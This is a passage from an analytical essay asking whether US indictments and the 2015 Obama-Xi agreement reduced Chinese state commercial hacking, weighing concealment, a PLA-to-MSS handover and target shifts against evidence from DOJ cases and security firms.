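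The difficulty with Goldsmith's explanation is that Xi had already learned a good deal from Mandiant's report and Obama's complaints in 2013, yet hacking was still at or near its peak in April 2014. But the indictment did give a leader worried about discipline useful new information, because it named officers and alleged that state-owned firms were hiring the unit. The explanation is more plausible if Xi already knew about the hacking but didn't know who was profiting from it.

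MIT Technology Review also raised the possibility that Chinese leaders knew about the unauthorised hacking and chose to ignore it. In that case, they would have learned little from the indictment, but it would have made the hacking more embarrassing to ignore, which is closer to coercion. The review that PLA leaders reportedly carried out with Xi's approval is consistent with both explanations. If exposure works by informing Xi, it can stop only the thefts he doesn't want, and Goldsmith acknowledged that nobody knew how much commercial theft Xi would tolerate.

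### Modernisation and indiscriminate collection

By October 2016 Lewis was attributing China's compliance to Beijing's wish to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. He told MIT Technology Review that giving up commercial hacking was no great loss to China but "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". This would explain why Beijing could make the promise with little loss but still had to impose it on its own soldiers. However, Lewis was explaining why China kept its word after September 2015, and the same motives don't explain why hacking began to fall in 2014. His earlier view that the indictments had hurt is compatible with this one, since an embarrassed army may be easier to reform.

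The Cipher Brief article proposed a further motive, that China wanted to innovate for itself and had realised that theft discouraged its companies from doing so. This may also help explain why Beijing accepted the agreement, but such a gradual change of mind seems unlikely to have halved the number of intrusions in a single summer.

Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, an international security think tank, questioned how much of the hacking had been commercial. He told MIT Technology Review that Chinese hackers used to work like a "vacuum cleaner", taking large amounts of data and sorting through it later. A hacker after solar technology with military uses might pick up price lists along with the designs, and American investigators would see commercial theft. If the hackers then became more selective, commercial espionage would appear to fall even if Beijing had never made it a priority.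 Austin also noted that some 400 Chinese firms could have used the files stolen from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, so it wasn't clear which of them the files were meant for.

His explanation fits FireEye's description of a threat that had become "less voluminous but more focused", but it fits the indictment much less well. According to prosecutors, the hackers broke into SolarWorld at least thirteen times in 2012, while it was fighting a trade case against Chinese manufacturers. They targeted particular executives and other employees, and took cash-flow spreadsheets, production costs and its lawyers' confidential advice on the case. They also stole emails about strategy from the steelworkers' union, which had no military technology. Some commercial theft may have been a by-product of careless collection, but these hackers were deliberately seeking commercial information.

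### Whether pressure tipped the decision

The domestic explanations do not rule out American pressure, because most of the motives behind them existed well before 2014. Xi had wanted a cleaner and more obedient army since he took power in late 2012, and military scholars had wanted a unified cyber force for longer. Neither aim explains why hacking started to fall when it did. The indictment and the purge of Xu and his associates could each have made these aims urgent. The two events came within six weeks of each other, too close together for FireEye's monthly count to separate their effects.

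MIT Technology Review suggested that American actions may have helped bring matters to a "tipping point". Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, told the magazine his guess was that Chinese leaders then sent their hackers the message, "Guys, cool the hot-rodding." He thought the leaders would still let them take what was worth stealing, as long as they were less obvious about it. Such an order would have reduced the number of intrusions FireEye detected, whether or not it reduced the theft.

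## 2017 onward: concealment, transfer to civilian spies and the return of theft

If Chertoff was right that Beijing mainly wanted its hackers to be less obvious, the fall in FireEye's count does not reliably show how much they stole. This suspicion became more common after 2017, as American prosecutors charged hackers linked to the MSS and security firms saw Chinese intrusions rise again. But it combines several claims with different implications.

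One possible explanation for the decline is that the same hackers carried on but hid better. If so, their methods should have changed around mid-2014, when the count began to fall, and investigators should since have found many old intrusions from the quiet years. Another is that the PLA handed its commercial hacking to the MSS and its contractors, as in Mattis's worst case. Army groups should then have gone quiet while the ministry's groups became busier, perhaps after a lull during the handover. Another is that the hackers changed their targets, either by becoming more selective or by moving to other countries. American companies would then really have suffered fewer break-ins. The remaining break-ins should be concentrated on what Beijing wanted most if the hackers became more selective, and break-ins abroad should have increased if they moved.

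### Better hiding

There is little evidence that the hackers changed their methods in 2014. FireEye saw no coordinated change, and the changes it did see seemed to have local causes. One group had used the same tools since 2009. After a report exposed one of them in late 2014, the group built replacements, including some that were harder to detect, but kept using some of its old tools. CrowdStrike also found hackers using their usual methods in the weeks after the agreement. However, security firms can only describe the groups they still see, so a group that had learned to hide completely would look the same to them as one that had stopped.

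Hackers can also hide who they are without hiding the break-in. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cites security experts who said in June of that year that Chinese state hackers were using generic tools, which left few distinctive traces. A count like FireEye's would leave out any such intrusion that a victim found but nobody could link to China. However, these observations don't show that the hackers were already doing this in 2014 or 2015.

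Segal quotes Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official, on another way hackers can improve: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." Hackers who can reliably get into the right network need fewer break-ins. If Chinese hackers had gained this ability, the fall in intrusions would be real, but China might have lost little from it.

### Russia, Asia and a narrower list of targets

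The best evidence that hackers shifted to targets in other countries comes from the security company Kaspersky. It counted 194 cases of Chinese hacking in Russian industries, including defence, nuclear power and aviation, in the first seven months of 2016, against 72 in the whole of 2015 (Japan Times, 2016). The newspaper called this an almost threefold rise, but the monthly rate rose more than fourfold, from 6 to about 28. Proofpoint, another security company, also reported an increase.

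This surge came too late to explain most of the decline in FireEye's count. Kaspersky saw relatively little Chinese hacking in Russia in 2015, and by that September the American figures had already fallen a long way. Some hackers may still have turned to Russia after the agreement. Dark Reading's *Chinese Cyberspies Pivot To Russia In Wake Of Obama-Xi Pact* reports that Raiu thought they had, in search of new sources of intellectual property. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* cautions that they may have been freelancers rather than state hackers, looking elsewhere because American companies were now off limits. If either account is right, the agreement restrained at least some hackers. But military spies also routinely target defence and nuclear firms, so the Russian cases may not have been commercial theft diverted from America.

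The same caution applies to Asia. Segal and Laskai report that China increased its attacks in other countries in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia, while reducing them in the United States. FireEye's examples from Asia include government targets in Vietnam and Mongolia and dissidents in Hong Kong, and the firm thought much of this activity was traditional political and security espionage.

The idea that hackers became choosier about American targets has better support. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that most detected Chinese operations against American private industry focused on defence contractors with security clearances or on technology and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. Beijing could claim that attacking either served national security, a purpose the agreement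 arguably allowed. Hackers who wanted to respect the agreement's wording while still collecting useful technology would probably have chosen much the same targets.

### From the army to the ministry

The idea of a handover to civilian spies became prominent with Nakashima's November story in The Washington Post, *Following U.S. indictments* (2015). Its full headline described a move of commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency, but the passages that Wittes quotes make a weaker claim. They describe the ministry as continuing its own commercial espionage, which doesn't establish that it had taken over the army's.

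*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Kozy, 2022) makes the fullest case for a handover. Adam Kozy, who had worked for the FBI and CrowdStrike, described several reasons for China's leaders to prefer the Ministry of State Security to the army. The army's hackers were easy to detect, and security firms kept exposing them. After Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, CrowdStrike exposed another 3PLA unit, 61486, in 2014. The ministry also found it easier to recruit, because its hackers didn't have to live in military dormitories or do physical training. Kozy mentions a candidate who had been approached by the PLA but chose the ministry, partly for better pay and more freedom.

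Using contractors also let the ministry end operations easily and let Beijing deny involvement, because outsiders stood between the ministry's officers and the victims. One of the ministry's bureaus reviewed software for the government, which gave it early knowledge of security flaws. Xi may also have trusted the ministry more after purging some of its senior officials. In 2015 he appointed a new minister, Chen Wenqing, formerly a deputy head of the party's anti-corruption watchdog.

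These are good reasons for a handover, but Kozy has no order or document showing that one took place. He says the army's cyber espionage work was "likely handed over" around the time Chen took charge and the PLA began its reforms, which would be too late to have started a decline in 2014. The ministry had also been hiring the army's former hackers for years. According to Kozy, the PLA trained Tan Dailin as a student in 2005 and probably paid him to hack American defence networks in 2006. By about 2012 Tan was probably working as a contractor for the ministry. This looks more like hackers moving gradually to the ministry than a transfer ordered after the indictment.

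Using the ministry did not end hacking for private profit either. Kozy lists less moonlighting among the ministry's advantages, but he also says that it tolerates contractors who commit crimes for money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes two men who allegedly worked with the ministry's Guangdong branch while attacking victims for personal gain. If Xi moved commercial hacking to the ministry, he doesn't seem to have done it mainly to end corruption.

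Most of the major Chinese hacking cases that American prosecutors have announced since 2017 involve the ministry or its contractors. But if the 2024 charges against Jia Wei of Unit 61786 are right, at least one army unit was still stealing commercial secrets from Motorola Solutions in 2017. On this evidence, the ministry became more important relative to the army, though perhaps partly because the army was doing less.

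### Thefts from the quiet years

The 2017 and 2018 charges are the best public source on what Chinese hackers were stealing while the count was low. But they cover long periods, and many of the thefts took place before the decline or can't be dated precisely.

In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm*, they had read stolen emails from an employee of Moody's Analytics in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 they allegedly took about 407 gigabytes of commercial data from Siemens about its energy, technology and transport businesses. The announcement doesn't give the month, so this theft may have come before the agreement.

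The third victim, the American company Trimble, is the clearest case of theft after the agreement. Between December 2015 and March 2016, the men allegedly stole at least 275 megabytes of data, including trade secrets about a satellite navigation system for mobile devices. Prosecutors say the files would have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research and development. They also say the technology had no military applications, which would make the theft hard to justify on national security grounds.

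The Chinese state's responsibility is less clear. The Justice Department's announcement did not accuse it, although CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, notes in *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)* that Boyusec is thought to be an MSS contractor. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) report that Washington had asked Beijing for help with the case and brought the charges after receiving "no meaningful response". Beijing had promised in 2015 to answer such requests promptly. Its failure to do so doesn't prove that it ordered the theft, but it does show that Beijing wasn't treating Boyusec as a criminal gang it wanted to catch.

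The next case is less informative about the period after the agreement, because the charges don't cover anything after Xi's promise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, from October 2018, accuses officers of the ministry's Jiangsu branch of running a campaign to steal the technology behind an airliner engine while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable one. The alleged hacking began in January 2010 and continued until at least May 2015, when a parts maker in Oregon found and removed the malware. Most of the incidents with specific dates happened before mid-2014. So the ministry was stealing for commercial purposes long before any handover, and kept trying for about a year after the indictment of the army officers.

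The December 2018 charges against two members of a group called APT10 are more important. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there. From about 2014 into 2018, APT10 allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms' clients. The campaign reached at least 12 countries, and the announcement lists 14 victim companies, including manufacturers, a financial institution, a biotechnology firm and a mining company. The announcement doesn't date the individual thefts, but the campaign continued throughout the period when FireEye's count was falling.

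In 2021 US prosecutors charged four people over a hacking campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* identifies three of them as officers of the ministry's Hainan branch. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, lists six of the American targets, including an airline, an aircraft servicing company and two defence contractors. ITIF takes such cases as proof that the agreement was "naive". They do show that the ministry kept hacking companies, but the 2021 charges cover a seven-year campaign and don't show whether it did so less often in 2016 than in 2013.

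### The verdicts of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was continuing its "policy and practice, spanning more than a decade," of breaking into American companies' networks. The finding helped justify the Trump administration's tariffs, so the office had a reason to present the strongest case it could.

Elsa Kania, a specialist on China's military, objected in The Strategist the following month that most of the thefts described in the trade report, including 3PLA's attacks on SolarWorld and Westinghouse, took place before 2015. In the second part of her article, *Careful what you wish for* (2018), she found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement. She accepted that theft had continued and that public information covered only a fraction of it, and she counted the Boyusec case among the clearer violations. Her objection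 is strong against using the March report to show that nothing had changed. It has less force against the later charges, since prosecutors announced the APT10 case eight months after she wrote.

In the summer of 2018, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported that Chinese activity was continuing "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. In July, Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018) quoted Lewis, of CSIS, as saying of the agreement that "Most people think it's holding", although Lewis feared that the trade war could break it. But in September, Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* reported that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany.

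By November American officials were openly saying that China had broken the agreement. The Trade Representative reported in an update that theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds today" of the agreement. In December Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that APT10's alleged conduct violated it (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

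These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The counterintelligence centre compared 2018 with the years before the agreement, while Joyce described a resurgence over the previous year. Chinese hacking could well have been increasing in 2018 but still below its earlier level. The agreement could also have reduced hacking without China fully complying with it. The Trimble theft, if the state was behind it, breached the agreement at a time when FireEye was recording very few intrusions.

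### Why the theft returned

Goldsmith and Williams concluded that the deal "didn't do much". They thought the apparent slowdown was more likely due to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on unauthorised hacking. They argued more broadly that indictments did China very little harm, while the stolen information was worth billions of dollars. The United States had threatened sanctions over commercial hacking for more than three years without imposing any on China. According to press reports cited by Goldsmith and Williams, the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, blocked a proposal to add sanctions to the APT10 charges because he feared they would derail trade talks.

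They make a good case that American penalties were too weak to stop the theft for good, but a weaker one that the agreement had little effect in the first place. The evidence for better concealment comes mostly from later years, and Xi's crackdown doesn't rule out American influence. Goldsmith himself had argued in 2016 that Washington helped Xi carry out the crackdown by exposing the hackers.

In the same month, Segal and Laskai offered two explanations for the return of theft. The first was that Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage and "just intended to stop getting caught". It was already planning to move the work from the army to the ministry, and got diplomatic credit for doing so. Hacking dipped while the new arrangements took shape and then recovered. The second was that the agreement, or at least the wish for good relations behind it, had restrained Chinese hacking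 for a time, but China saw little reason to keep holding back once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

The first reading explains why the ministry appears so often in the later charges. It explains the length and depth of the dip less well, because the ministry's hackers in Jiangsu and Tianjin were already at work in 2014 and didn't need time to get started. FireEye also said in 2018 that inactive Chinese groups had become active again. That sounds more like old groups resuming work than new ones replacing them, although FireEye may not have known which agency each group served.

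The second reading has a problem with dates. In September 2018 CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said the increase had been going on for a year and a half, which would put its start in early 2017. The Trade Representative opened its investigation only in August 2017, and the first resulting tariffs came in July 2018. China may have expected a confrontation as soon as Donald Trump took office, but in October 2017 the two governments were still publicly reaffirming the agreement. So the trade war can't have started the return, though it may well have removed whatever restraint was left.

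### Whether enough hidden theft has surfaced

In 2016, the lack of detected intrusions could have meant that Chinese hackers were holding back or that they were hiding their work better. The two explanations should be easier to tell apart by now, because hidden intrusions tend to come to light as investigators trace old malware, victims examine their records and prosecutors build cases. Goldsmith and Williams point to one that did, the hack of the hotel chain Marriott, which continued after Xi's promise and became public only in 2018. The hackers took personal data rather than trade secrets, but the case shows that a large theft could stay hidden for years.

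The cases made public so far are too few to explain the fall in FireEye's count. Even if all 14 companies on the APT10 list, all six of ITIF's Hainan targets, Siemens and Trimble had hackers in their networks in early 2016, and FireEye had missed every one, that would add only 22 compromises. The monthly count had fallen by more than 50 since early 2013. The real addition is probably much smaller, because many of these intrusions must have happened in other years and FireEye may already have known about some of them. Its 2016 report describes a group collecting navigation files at an unnamed American technology company until March of that year, which sounds a lot like the Trimble case.

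Criminal charges are a poor measure of how much hacking took place. The 2014 indictment named only a handful of victims of Unit 61398, which Mandiant had linked to intrusions at 141 organisations. There may be many more victims from the quiet years whom no prosecutor has named. But security firms and intelligence agencies had not revised their view of the decline by 2018. FireEye still described the returning groups as having been inactive, and the counterintelligence centre still put Chinese activity below its level before the agreement. Both were looking back more than two years later, well beyond the delay of almost 200 days that made FireEye's last figures unreliable.

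The APT10 campaign could have kept a good deal of commercial information flowing to China while FireEye's count of break-ins stayed low. Kania cites an estimate that the campaign's intrusions could have given access to "potentially thousands" of client networks. If FireEye detected the break-in at a service provider but not the thefts from the provider's clients, it would have recorded one compromise where there were many victims.
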